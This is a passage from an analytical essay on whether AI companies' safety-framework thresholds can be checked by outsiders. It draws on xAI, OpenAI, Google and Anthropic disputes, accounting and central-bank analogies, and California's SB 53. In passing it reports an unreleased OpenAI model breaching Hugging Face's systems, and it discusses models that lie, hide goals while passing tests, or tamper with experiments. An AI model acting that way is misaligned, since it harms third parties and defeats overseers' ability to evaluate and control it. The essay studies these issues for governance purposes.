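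The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the Midas Project asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these showed it could launch the model safely. The following week, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along, and that the public had used it for seven days while Google pointed to the evaluation of its predecessor.

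That inference is plausible but unproven, and this account comes from the organisation that made the complaint. The score comparison is also a little unfair, since part of the gap may come from the extra time Deep Think spends on each answer rather than from a better underlying model.

The clause's vague wording played almost no part in the argument. Google didn't claim that a jump from 31 to 85 per cent was immaterial. The two sides disagreed about which model was running and which tests Google had done, and only Google knew. Outsiders still couldn't have found this out under a precise clause, such as one requiring new evaluations after any gain of ten points on a named benchmark.

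A promise to publish a model card on the day of each release would have helped more, because anyone could have seen whether Google had kept it. The clause, as Gallagher quotes it, requires Google to evaluate the model but not to publish the results. If Google did run additional tests before the launch, it may have complied fully.

### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026) reported that experts suspected OpenAI had already crossed its own red lines. They asked whether the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, at which OpenAI requires safeguards even during development. Some also questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment for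 large-scale internal use. The same safeguards had been at issue in February, in the unresolved dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

Outsiders had unusually direct evidence because a real model had broken into a real company, but the incident couldn't settle the question. OpenAI's Critical level concerns, in broad terms, what a model can do without human help against well-defended targets. One break-in shows only that a model could defeat one set of defences. Applying the definition also requires knowing how strong those defences were, how much help the model had, and whether it could do the same elsewhere. OpenAI and Hugging Face were in a better position than the public to answer those questions.

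OpenAI's August announcement about Astra and its September confirmation that Astra was Critical didn't resolve the matter either, because a different model was behind the July breach (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI paused some of its research runs, including those in which its most advanced models could execute code. It also raised the security standards for the environments in which it trains and tests models, and reported that meeting these standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In August, it also announced partial halts in training. OpenAI may have acted mainly because of the incident itself, and outsiders cannot tell how much its critics contributed.

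### Missing risk tiers

At the end of May 2026, OpenAI introduced its Frontier Governance Framework, which sorts several kinds of risk into tiers. In September, OpenAI faced a complaint that it had published no risk tiers for the models it had released since May.

This sort of complaint should be among the easiest to check, because readers can see whether the documents published with each model include a tier. They would still have to show that OpenAI had promised to publish one, since a company can assign a tier in its internal risk assessment without promising to announce it. Having two frameworks complicates matters further, because OpenAI still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and a rating under one document might or might not satisfy the other.

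The table compares the five disputes.

| Dispute | Clause | Who raised it | Public evidence | Company's reply | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, August 2025 | Dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK | AI Lab Watch, then The Information | 71.9%, in xAI's model card | Result not a serious concern for a coding model | xAI dropped the limit by June 2026 |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Misalignment safeguards for High cyber models in wide internal use | The Midas Project | OpenAI's High rating and its account of its monitoring | Wording ambiguous; autonomy also needed | No known enforcement; framework under revision by August |
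| Google, February 2026 | Evaluations after a "material increase in performance" | The Midas Project | Benchmark scores; a new model card a week later | Earlier evaluations applied, and Google had done more | No known change |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Safeguards during development for Critical models | Experts quoted by Fortune | The breach of Hugging Face | Later rated a different model, Astra, as Critical | Paused research runs, tighter security, framework under revision |
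| OpenAI, September 2026 | Risk tiers in a framework written for new laws | Outside critics | No tiers published for models since May | No public reply known | No known action by California's attorney general |

### What settled the facts

In the disputes over Grok Code Fast 1 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the two sides agreed on most of the facts. Precision can't explain the agreement in both cases, because xAI's clause had an exact number while OpenAI's depended on a rating that the company assigned by judgement. But both companies disclosed the relevant facts. xAI published the score that counted against it, and OpenAI published both its rating and the limits of its monitoring. Where the company kept such facts to itself, as Google did, the two sides never got to argue about what the clause meant.

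The Midas Project and AI Lab Watch work mostly from model cards, system cards and published frameworks, so companies have an incentive to disclose less and give these groups less to find. xAI could have left the MASK result out of its card. Someone might still have run the test on the released model, but xAI could have disputed their method, and the case against it would have been weaker.

Once the facts were public, the argument moved to which models and uses the clause covered. xAI pointed to its model's purpose, and OpenAI to its model's lack of autonomy. The numerical limit still affected which defences were available. OpenAI could deny that it had broken its promise. xAI never claimed that 71.9 per cent was within the limit or that the framework exempted coding models. It only excused the result, arguing that it wasn't worrying.

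These cases therefore give premise 3 modest support. A precise limit made a breach harder to deny, provided that the company also published the result. But a stricter number would not have constrained either company much more. Lowering xAI's limit from 50 to 40 per cent would not have changed the argument about Grok Code Fast 1, whereas adding "for every model we release, whatever we expect people to use it for" would have ruled out xAI's excuse. Similarly, OpenAI could have prevented its dispute by specifying whether the safeguards depended on autonomy. Drafters who want outsiders to agree about breaches should probably spend as much effort on scope as on thresholds.

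### Whether anyone paid a price

No company is publicly known to have paid a fine over any of the five disputes. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, months after xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, so it did not cover that release. It did cover the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, and Nolan reported that a proven violation could cost OpenAI millions of dollars. No enforcement action by California's attorney general has become public since, though an undisclosed investigation may be under way.

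The xAI case is the most discouraging for the argument from outside checking, because the checking worked and still didn't deter xAI. In the earlier formula, a promise deters a company when its gain from breaking it is smaller than (d − f)L. Here the chance of detection, d, was close to 1 because xAI published the result itself, and the chance of a false finding, f, was close to zero because the limit was exact. The penalty for being found out, L, was a critical blog post, a news story and some poor grades, and xAI evidently thought the release was worth it. Better wording could have added little deterrence, because the weakness was almost entirely in the penalty.

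In the summer of 2026, OpenAI delayed research and tightened its security after a break-in at another company and OpenAI's own assessment of Astra. This was the only large burden that any of the companies reported. OpenAI acted without an outsider first having to prove that it had breached the Preparedness Framework.

xAI and OpenAI both turned to changing the text. xAI replaced its limit with a promise to keep risk acceptable. OpenAI had promised in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, before the Midas Project complained, to write its narrower interpretation into future versions of the framework, and by August 2026 it was rewriting the document. Some of these changes may be improvements, and a clearer clause would at least prevent the same dispute from happening again. But if OpenAI adopts the reading it defended in February, a model like GPT-5.3-Codex will clearly comply without any of the safeguards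 that the Midas Project found missing.

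## What a precise threshold leaves out

A company can obey an exact limit, prove that it did so, and still release a dangerous model. Premise 4 of the argument for precise rules is that the restraint gained outweighs the losses from precision, which can be considerable. A threshold may hold back safe models and let dangerous ones through, exclude evidence the chosen measure doesn't capture, tempt companies to target the number instead of safety, and go out of date as models change. Whether these losses are worth accepting depends on who would make the decision without the threshold.

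### Errors on both sides of the line

A capability threshold can block a safe model and allow a dangerous one, just as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour forbids driving at 55 on an empty road at noon but allows 50 in fog. Suppose a company promises not to release any model that scores above 80 per cent on a written virology test. One model scores 85 because it has memorised textbooks, but it is no help to anyone in a laboratory. Another scores 75 but is very good at working out why an experiment failed, which may matter more to an attacker. Under the rule, the company can release the second model but not the first.

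Moving the threshold mostly reduces one error by increasing the other: releasing dangerous models or needlessly delaying safe ones. If releasing a dangerous model does as much harm as 20 needless delays, the company should keep lowering the threshold as long as each extra dangerous model it catches means delaying fewer than 20 more safe ones. But unless the score separates safe models from dangerous ones perfectly, some errors will remain at any threshold.

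A more detailed rule can reduce these errors, and Kaplow attributed some of them to simple rules rather than to rules in general. The company could add a practical test, or a lower limit for models that can operate lab equipment. But it has to write these details before it sees the model, and each one gives outsiders more to check.

### What MASK can't detect

xAI's limit on lying, which led to the clearest public breach so far, had little to do with the danger it was meant to control. Stein-Perlman thought the limit close to meaningless even for models that met it.

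The main objection is that the MASK benchmark tests for the wrong fault. A model that lies on it is putting helpfulness ahead of honesty, but people who worry about losing control of AI fear a model that has its own goals and behaves well when it thinks it is being tested. Such a model would have a strong reason to do well on MASK.

Suppose that one model in ten has hidden goals, and that 85 per cent of those models pass the test, compared with 90 per cent of ordinary ones. The chance that a model has hidden goals after passing is then

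(0.1 × 0.85) ÷ (0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.095.

Passing the test has lowered the chance of danger from 10 per cent to 9.5. An outsider who reruns the test and gets the same score confirms that the company complied but learns almost nothing about the danger.

Stein-Perlman also considered 50 per cent far too lenient, partly because dodging a question doesn't count as lying. Grok 2, an older xAI model, lied on 63 per cent of the questions and was honest on only 14 per cent. A model that lied on 49 per cent and dodged the rest would meet xAI's limit without answering any question honestly.

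A stricter limit would fix the leniency but not the mismatch, because signs of hidden goals are more likely to turn up outside the test score, for example in a log showing that a model tampered with an experiment. A person deciding whether to release the model could weigh that log alongside the score, but under a rule based only on the score, the log would not affect the decision.

A poor proxy still has some use. Outsiders could learn something about xAI from the breach, if not about its model.

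### Leases that just missed the test

Accountants have decades of experience with companies that arrange deals around a numerical threshold. A company that leases an aircraft for most of the aircraft's working life is in much the same position as one that borrowed money to buy it, but a company that could treat the lease as an ordinary rental kept the debt off its balance sheet. From 1976, American accounting rules counted a lease as debt if it met any of several tests. Two of these were whether the lease ran for at least 75 per cent of the asset's expected life and whether the present value of the payments was at least 90 per cent of the asset's value.

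A lease of seven and a half years on a $1 million machine expected to last ten years went on the balance sheet. An almost identical lease, for seven years and five months with payments worth $899,000, could stay off it, and companies learned to write leases like that.

*Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, a paper on managers' incentives, describes the hope that bright-line tests will reduce the opportunity to manipulate the accounts because they reduce the need for judgement. According to the paper, earlier research doesn't support this. Managers tend to use exact rules to arrange deals that suit them, whatever the economic substance.

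Investors couldn't see the debt even though the companies kept to the rule and auditors could check that they did. An auditor could confirm, for example, that a lease ran for 74 per cent of a machine's life, below the 75 per cent threshold.

American and international rule-makers replaced these arrangements in 2016, and the new rules took effect for most large companies in 2019. Nearly all leases longer than a year now go on the balance sheet. This removed most of the benefit of falling just below the old threshold, though it also created a new threshold at twelve months. The American rules still distinguish two kinds of lease when measuring expenses, using the phrases "major part" and "substantially all". Companies may still interpret these using the old figures of 75 and 90 per cent, but much less now depends on them.

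In *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011) asked nearly 100 American financial reporting executives how they would treat hypothetical leases. Executives working under a less precise rule were less inclined to keep debt off the balance sheet, even though looser wording gives managers more room to argue. *How Principles Based Accounting Standards Impact Litigation* (2017), by the economic consultancy Brattle, suggests that fear of lawsuits may explain this result. An executive who relied on judgement has to defend that judgement, without the ready defence of having passed an exact test.

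This finding counts against the argument that precision restrains companies, but it comes from hypothetical deals. *The standard-setters' toolkit* examined real retail and transport companies in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US, some of which had switched from one set of accounting rules to another. Neither leaving out bright-line tests nor explicitly requiring companies to apply the underlying principle materially increased the number of leases they treated as debt. The wording of a rule may matter less in practice than in laboratory experiments.

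The type of auditor also matters. Jamal and Tan (2010), in *Joint Effects of Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Standards and Auditor Type*, gave experienced managers an incentive to hide a lease and studied how the type of rule and the type of auditor jointly affect how far managers will go to hide it. Less precise rules therefore have their best record where a professional auditor reads the accounts and a court may later review them, but most AI safety frameworks have had neither form of review.

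An AI company could do the equivalent of the 74 per cent lease by training a model on questions like those in a test until its score falls just under the limit. Stein-Perlman expected a low MASK score to become less meaningful as developers worked towards it. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Training a model to lie less on MASK may also make it lie less elsewhere, but outsiders who see only the score can't tell whether it has.

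### Tests that go out of date

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was fairly specific about testing and called for new tests every three months. Within a year, the company had trouble following some of the details. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late because staff had used the time to get better results out of them. It had also replaced some placeholder tasks named in the policy with ones it considered more informative, and then noticed that the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first.

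Both departures from the text probably made the testing better. Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months after finding that the shorter one led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It also stopped naming tests in advance, because its best tests changed so often that getting the board to approve each one was impractical, and a fixed test could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted.

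Anthropic's original policy set a threshold for models' ability to copy themselves and keep running without human help, and required stronger safeguards for models that reached it. By 2024 the company had decided that this level of ability didn't call for those safeguards, so it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts more testing.

These reasons are plausible, but a company that wanted to weaken its policy would give the same ones. A threshold that often needs revising therefore loses some of the credibility that precision was supposed to give it.

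### Three ways to decide on 100 releases

Suppose companies want to release 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model does society 100 units of harm, and holding back a safe one does 5. The table compares a rule based on a test score with two people who can look at all the evidence. One is impartial, and the other gains from releasing models. The error rates are invented.

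| Who decides | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score rule | 3 | 9 | 345 |
| Impartial judge | 1 | 3 | 115 |
| Judge with a stake in release | 6 | 1 | 605 |

The impartial judge makes fewer errors of both kinds than the rule, so it does better however the two kinds are weighted. The interested judge holds back fewer safe models than the rule does but releases twice as many dangerous ones. At these error rates, the rule is better than the interested judge whenever a dangerous release is more than about 2.7 times as bad as a needless delay, which hardly anyone would dispute for catastrophic risks. The interested judge does even worse than a blanket ban, which would hold back all 90 safe models, for a total harm of 450.

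Outsiders often don't know which judge they have. If p is the chance that the judge is the interested one, the expected cost of relying on judgement is

115 + 490p,

which exceeds the rule's 345 once p is above about 0.47. Someone who thinks a company slightly more likely than not to be impartial should prefer its judgement, and someone who thinks the reverse should prefer the rule. Much of the disagreement about precise thresholds may really be about p.

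The rule can also lose its advantage over the interested judge. If it allows the release of three additional dangerous models because companies tune their models to the test or the test becomes outdated, its loss rises to 645, and it does worse than the judge it was supposed to guard against. A precise rule therefore needs a proxy that continues to track the danger. Maintaining that proxy requires people who understand the models, and most of them work for the companies.

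### How much freedom to give a central bank

Economists have studied how much discretion to allow someone who knows more than others but has a motive to misuse that knowledge. In *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005) consider a central bank that has a reason to surprise people with inflation, like Kydland and Prescott's, and that also knows something about the economy that the public doesn't. Ideally the bank would act on this knowledge, but it can also use it as an excuse by repeatedly claiming that conditions call for a stimulus.

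If the bank had no private information, there would be no case for discretion. Society could then tell the bank what to do, as Kehoe explains in the Minneapolis Fed's *The Veil of Discretion*.

In a 2004 working-paper version, Athey and colleagues give an example that makes the trade-off easy to calculate. Let T be the strength of the bank's temptation, and let s be the standard deviation of its private information about how harmful inflation currently is. The ideal policy adjusts inflation by half of what that information would call for on its own. A bank with complete freedom makes exactly this adjustment but also adds T to inflation every year. A bank that must keep to a fixed rate adds nothing and adjusts nothing. Compared with the ideal, complete freedom loses T²/2 on average and the fixed rate loses s²/4, so freedom is better only if

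s² > 2T².

When T and s are both 2, the loss is 2 under freedom and 1 under the fixed rate. If s rises to 4, the loss under the fixed rate rises to 4, while the loss under freedom stays at 2. The loss from a rigid rule grows with how much the bank knows, and the loss from freedom grows with the strength of the bank's temptation.

The best arrangement usually lies between these extremes. For a broad class of economies, Athey and colleagues find that society should cap inflation and let the bank choose freely below the cap. The cap should be lower when the temptation is larger relative to the private information. If the temptation is severe enough, the cap always binds, leaving the bank no discretion. The simplicity of this result depends on a technical condition about how the private information is distributed. Fujiwara's *The Optimal Degree of Monetary-Discretion in a New Keynesian Model*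 uses a different model of the economy and finds that the bank needs a lower limit as well as an upper one, and that both should depend on what has happened before.

AI companies have a lot of private information about their models and a strong motive to release them, so both sides of the trade-off apply. The result also shows that bright lines and judgement are compatible. A company could refuse to release any model that scores above a set threshold on a test, and use its judgement only to hold back models that score below it.

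In the example of the 100 releases, suppose a model is released only if the score rule and the interested judge both allow it. If their errors are independent, the pair releases 1.8 dangerous models on average (10 × 0.3 × 0.6) and holds back 9.9 safe ones, at a cost of about 230, which is much lower than the cost of using either alone. But if the judge overlooks the same dangerous models as the rule, the judge catches none that the rule missed, and the cost stays near 345.

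The comparison with central banks is weaker in one respect. The public can check whether a bank has kept inflation under its cap, but nobody can see how dangerous a model is, so a precise safety rule has to cap a proxy and has all of that proxy's faults.

Kehoe also recommends a milder use of numbers, in which the Fed announces numerical targets and explains the reasons to Congress in detail whenever it misses one by more than a set amount. Errors are more tolerable in a number that triggers an explanation than in one that triggers a halt. Whoever decides whether the number has been reached also faces less pressure, and that kind of pressure became a serious problem at Anthropic.

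### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Anthropic's original policy tied each capability threshold to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. If a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause. Anthropic defined ASL-3, which was aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, in detail. It left ASL-4 and above largely undefined and expected to fill them in later. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause.

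Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" around the thresholds. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

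The company added ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution in May 2025. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would let it persuade governments and rivals to act, but "we can't rule it out" was a weak argument for action.

Automated research raised the same difficulty. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for doing all the work of an entry-level researcher. But it admitted that ruling out this ability was getting harder and depended on "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

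Someone who favours precision could reply that these thresholds were too vague, since neither was a test score. If Anthropic had promised to act when a model got 80 per cent on a named biology test, it would have been clear whether a model had crossed the line. But Anthropic could already see that its models passed the tests. It didn't know whether passing them mattered, and no wording of the threshold could have settled that.

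Anthropic's other reasons have less to do with precision. One is that some of the safeguards it expected to need at higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". The new policy also argues that if careful companies pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Both are objections to a strict promise that binds only one company, and they would also have applied to a vaguely worded promise to pause, as long as Anthropic meant to keep it.

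Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The most demanding security measures are among the recommendations.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says the old policy would have required a pause or slowdown if Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. In Karnofsky's view, this could have badly damaged the company with little benefit to the public. Karnofsky therefore felt pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the Centre for the Governance of AI, also describes an incentive not to declare that thresholds have been crossed, which could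 give the public a misleading picture of the risk.

Karnofsky's account can support either side. It shows that attaching a drastic consequence to a threshold can corrupt the judgement about whether a model has crossed it. But it is also first-hand evidence that companies judge their own models under pressure, like the interested judge in the table. The trouble came from combining an exact consequence with a trigger the company assessed itself. If someone with no stake in the answer had done the assessment, that would have relieved the pressure without removing the consequence.

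### A factor of 1.97

Anthropic's current threshold for automated research is numerical, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, but the number did not remove the ambiguity. In August 2026 the company reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which had seen the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures.

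METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's broader estimate that capabilities have been advancing roughly twice as fast since October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. That range is too wide for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to be meaningful.

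METR saw far more information than most outsiders ever will, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) still found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. As Zinner explains, it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The clause reasonably allows for expectations, because by the time a benchmark shows that progress has doubled, the research behind it is already finished. But a forecast is even harder to check than a measurement, and Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which models it meant or how much acceleration it expects.

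Karnofsky predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about meeting a threshold once declaring one met no longer forced it to stop. Nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold, though it could easily have called the evidence inconclusive. That fits the prediction, but it is only one case, and the company also had legal reasons to be frank with investors.

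### What worked inside the company

Anthropic doesn't regard its earlier policy as a failure. It credits the policy with forcing the company to develop better safeguards, above all classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic built increasingly accurate classifiers to meet the ASL-3 requirements.

According to Karnofsky, making a model hard to trick takes work from many groups, including the engineers who run the production systems, the staff who deal with customers wrongly blocked by a classifier, and the partners who offer the model on their own platforms. Most of these people had other priorities. A published requirement with the leadership's support gave them a common goal, and people would object if anyone put it at risk. In his opinion, they responded because the goal was public, ambitious and achievable, and the threat of a pause had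 little to do with it.

The security half of ASL-3 went less smoothly. Staff disagreed about whether it aimed to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model's weights, or something much easier. Anthropic amended the text in May 2025 to exclude such insiders. More precise wording at the outset would have prevented this confusion, whether or not anyone outside Anthropic checked it.

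Karnofsky also worries that the requirement drew attention to a few prominent measures, such as limits on how fast data can leave the company's network, at the expense of ordinary security work. If so, staff were to some extent optimizing for the requirement, even though it wasn't a number and nobody was trying to cheat.

The new policy still sets some precise goals, but they don't bind the company. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological classifiers by 1 January 2027. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as completed on 6 October, almost three months early. Outsiders can check the date, but Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result. Anthropic was also moderately confident of reaching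 the goal, so meeting it is weak evidence that the company would have kept a promise it found painful.

### What the critics think Anthropic lost

Many critics objected less to the new policy than to how people had understood the old one. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Ulysses had himself tied to resist the Sirens. The employees contrasted the policy with vaguer promises and invited the commenter to hold Anthropic to it. Karnofsky accepts that the policy easily gave this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for that, but points out that the company had always kept the right to revise the policy.

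In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that the commitments Anthropic abandoned include one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. He describes the change as the end of an experiment in voluntary self-government, after which Anthropic will do what it thinks right and everyone else has to decide how far to trust it. He nevertheless thinks it would have been odd for Anthropic to stop building larger models just because the old policy required it to.

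Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first and became more positive. They think it makes Anthropic likelier to release models with unacceptable risks, because a report admitting to high risk won't cause the public scandal that breaking a promise to pause would have. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. But on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise to pause that they doubted Anthropic would ever have kept. An earlier version of the policy already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones.

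If they are right about that, Anthropic gave up less restraint than it appeared to. The loss is larger if the old promise was slowing the company down in ways outsiders couldn't see. Karnofsky's account of pressure to avoid declaring a threshold suggests that the promise was having some effect, since there would be no such pressure if the threshold didn't matter. Karnofsky also began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a year before it appeared, so the old text was not easy to change.

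A company that took both sides seriously could keep one precise threshold, set so high that nobody would need to argue about whether a model had crossed it, and use its judgement below that. OpenAI's fivefold threshold for faster research comes closer to this than Anthropic's doubling does. But a company that waits for such a high threshold will respond late. Once progress is five times faster, a safeguard that takes a year to build will arrive after five years' worth of advances at the old pace.

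## How legal liability affects the wording of commitments

Until SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, a company in California that broke its own safety framework risked little beyond criticism. The law made following the framework a legal duty, backed by fines. Fines strengthen the argument for precise rules by making broken promises more costly, but they also give companies a reason to promise less. Because companies write their own frameworks, they can reduce their risk of being fined by choosing commitments that nobody could prove they had broken.

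### What SB 53 requires

The law's strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it defines and assesses capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies as a result, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally.

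With each new frontier model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the other steps it took to follow the framework. It must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about its compliance or about catastrophic risk, although the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, depending on its severity.

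California therefore enforces rules that each company writes for itself. The attorney general only has to prove that the company departed from its own framework, not that a model was dangerous. That would be fairly easy if the framework contained the sentence "We will not release a model until an outside laboratory has tested it for 30 days", but close to impossible if the sentence were "We will seek outside testing where appropriate".

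The law allows either sentence. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a legislative analysis written shortly before the final vote, notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires companies to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company could probably address thresholds by saying that it considers all the evidence about each model and uses its judgement.

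The legislature was much more exact about its own rules. Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. California's Department of Technology must also review each year which companies the law should cover, and aim for definitions that people other than the developer can verify. Legislators thus accepted that outsiders should be able to check who has to write a framework, but didn't apply the same reasoning to what the framework contains.

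SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required companies to state their requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether they had followed them. Newsom objected mainly to the bill's focus on the largest models, not to this clause, but the later SB 53 left it out. Legislators also softened SB 53 before passing it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exemption and dropped a requirement for independent audits.

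### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is about as specific as California's law. Large developers have to publish a framework and follow it, but they choose most of the details. The main difference is that New York is giving oversight of developers to a new office in its Department of Financial Services.

The European Union asks for more in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories have to define "measurable" tiers of risk, base them on what models can do, and include at least one tier that the model hasn't yet reached. A framework template that METR (2025) drew mainly from the Code has headings for how a company decides that a risk is acceptable and when it expects to reach higher tiers. Companies submit their frameworks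 to the European Commission's AI Office, which can question them before anything has gone wrong.

Even this requirement hasn't consistently led companies to use numbers. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly for the EU, yet it describes its tiers for loss of control entirely in words. xAI dropped its 50 per cent limit on dishonesty from the version of its framework that borrowed the Code's terminology. A company can argue that a tier described in words is measurable if experts could agree on whether a model had reached it, so the requirement's effect depends largely on how strictly the AI Office interprets "measurable".

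### How strong the incentive is

The pull towards vague wording is easy to describe but harder to size. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it will break a certain promise next year, by accident or by choice. On the illustrative figures used earlier for how promises deter, outsiders who could see the facts would establish a breach 81 per cent of the time if the clause were precise and 30 per cent of the time if it were vague. With a fine of $1 million, precise wording raises the company's expected fines by

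0.10 × (0.81 − 0.30) × $1,000,000 = $51,000 a year.

A frontier developer would not notice a $51,000 fine. Critics of SB 53 sometimes say that its fines are too small to deter anyone, and also that its penalties push companies to write vaguely. If fines were the only consequence, the first complaint would weaken the second, because fines that small would give companies little reason to write vaguely.

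The incentive to avoid precise wording is stronger than the fine suggests. A lawsuit would also let the attorney general demand internal documents, and it might help investors or customers bring their own claims. Readers of a framework rarely reward exact wording, so even a small legal risk, which the company's lawyers are paid to notice, may outweigh the benefit of being precise.

When Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late in 2024, its policy was voluntary, so the delay was at worst embarrassing. Under SB 53, the same delay could count as a violation if the deadline were in the company's legal framework. A company might leave out the deadline for that reason alone, even if it fully intends to test its models well. The law reduces this risk by tying fines to severity, but a lawyer drafting the clause can't know how severe a court will consider a future violation.

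The ban on misleading statements may also encourage silence. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, because silence is safer than a statement a court might find misleading. The exemption for good faith should reassure honest speakers, and companies can't stay completely silent because they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. The worry applies more to interviews and blog posts, where executives have sometimes been franker than in their formal documents.

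### Puffery in securities law

For decades, American securities law has given companies a reason to word their commitments vaguely. Investors can sue a listed company for a false statement that affected its share price, but courts generally dismiss claims based on vague corporate optimism, such as "We are committed to the highest standards of safety." Lawyers call this puffery. A company that said "We inspected every site last year" could be liable if it hadn't, because that is a claim of fact.

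A leading case on ethics statements is *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard*, which the federal appeals court covering California decided in 2017. Hewlett-Packard had published a code of conduct and promoted its high ethical standards. In 2010 its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned after an investigation found that he had broken the code, and the share price fell. Investors argued that the company had misled them by promoting ethical standards that its chief executive was ignoring. The court rejected this argument, holding that a statement can mislead only if it is "capable of objective verification", and that the code expressed hopes about how people should behave rather than making a factual claim that everyone was behaving that way. It warned that treating such codes as factual claims could turn any corporate wrongdoing into securities fraud.

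Specific safety claims can expose a company to lawsuits from investors. Massey Energy, a coal company, had publicised its accident rate before an explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010. Investors alleged that the published rate was false, and in 2012 a federal court let their case proceed. The case settled for $265 million.

The Hewlett-Packard test is close to the definition of a verifiable breach, and a company benefits from making promises that fail the test. But the precedent doesn't apply neatly to SB 53. Under securities law, investors have to show that a company's statement was false or misleading when the company made it. SB 53 also punishes the breach itself, so a company that promised to test its models and then didn't couldn't defend itself by showing that the promise was sincere. Arguing that the promise was aspirational might still help, particularly if the clause contained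 words such as "aim" or "where appropriate". No court has yet publicly ruled on how to read a framework under SB 53.

### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic offers the best available test of whether liability makes companies' commitments vaguer, because it wrote one safety document for the law and kept another outside it. In September 2025 it endorsed SB 53, citing its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of the practices the law would formalise. Rather than use this policy to comply, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December, less than two weeks before the law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described Anthropic as the first major AI company to detail how it would comply.

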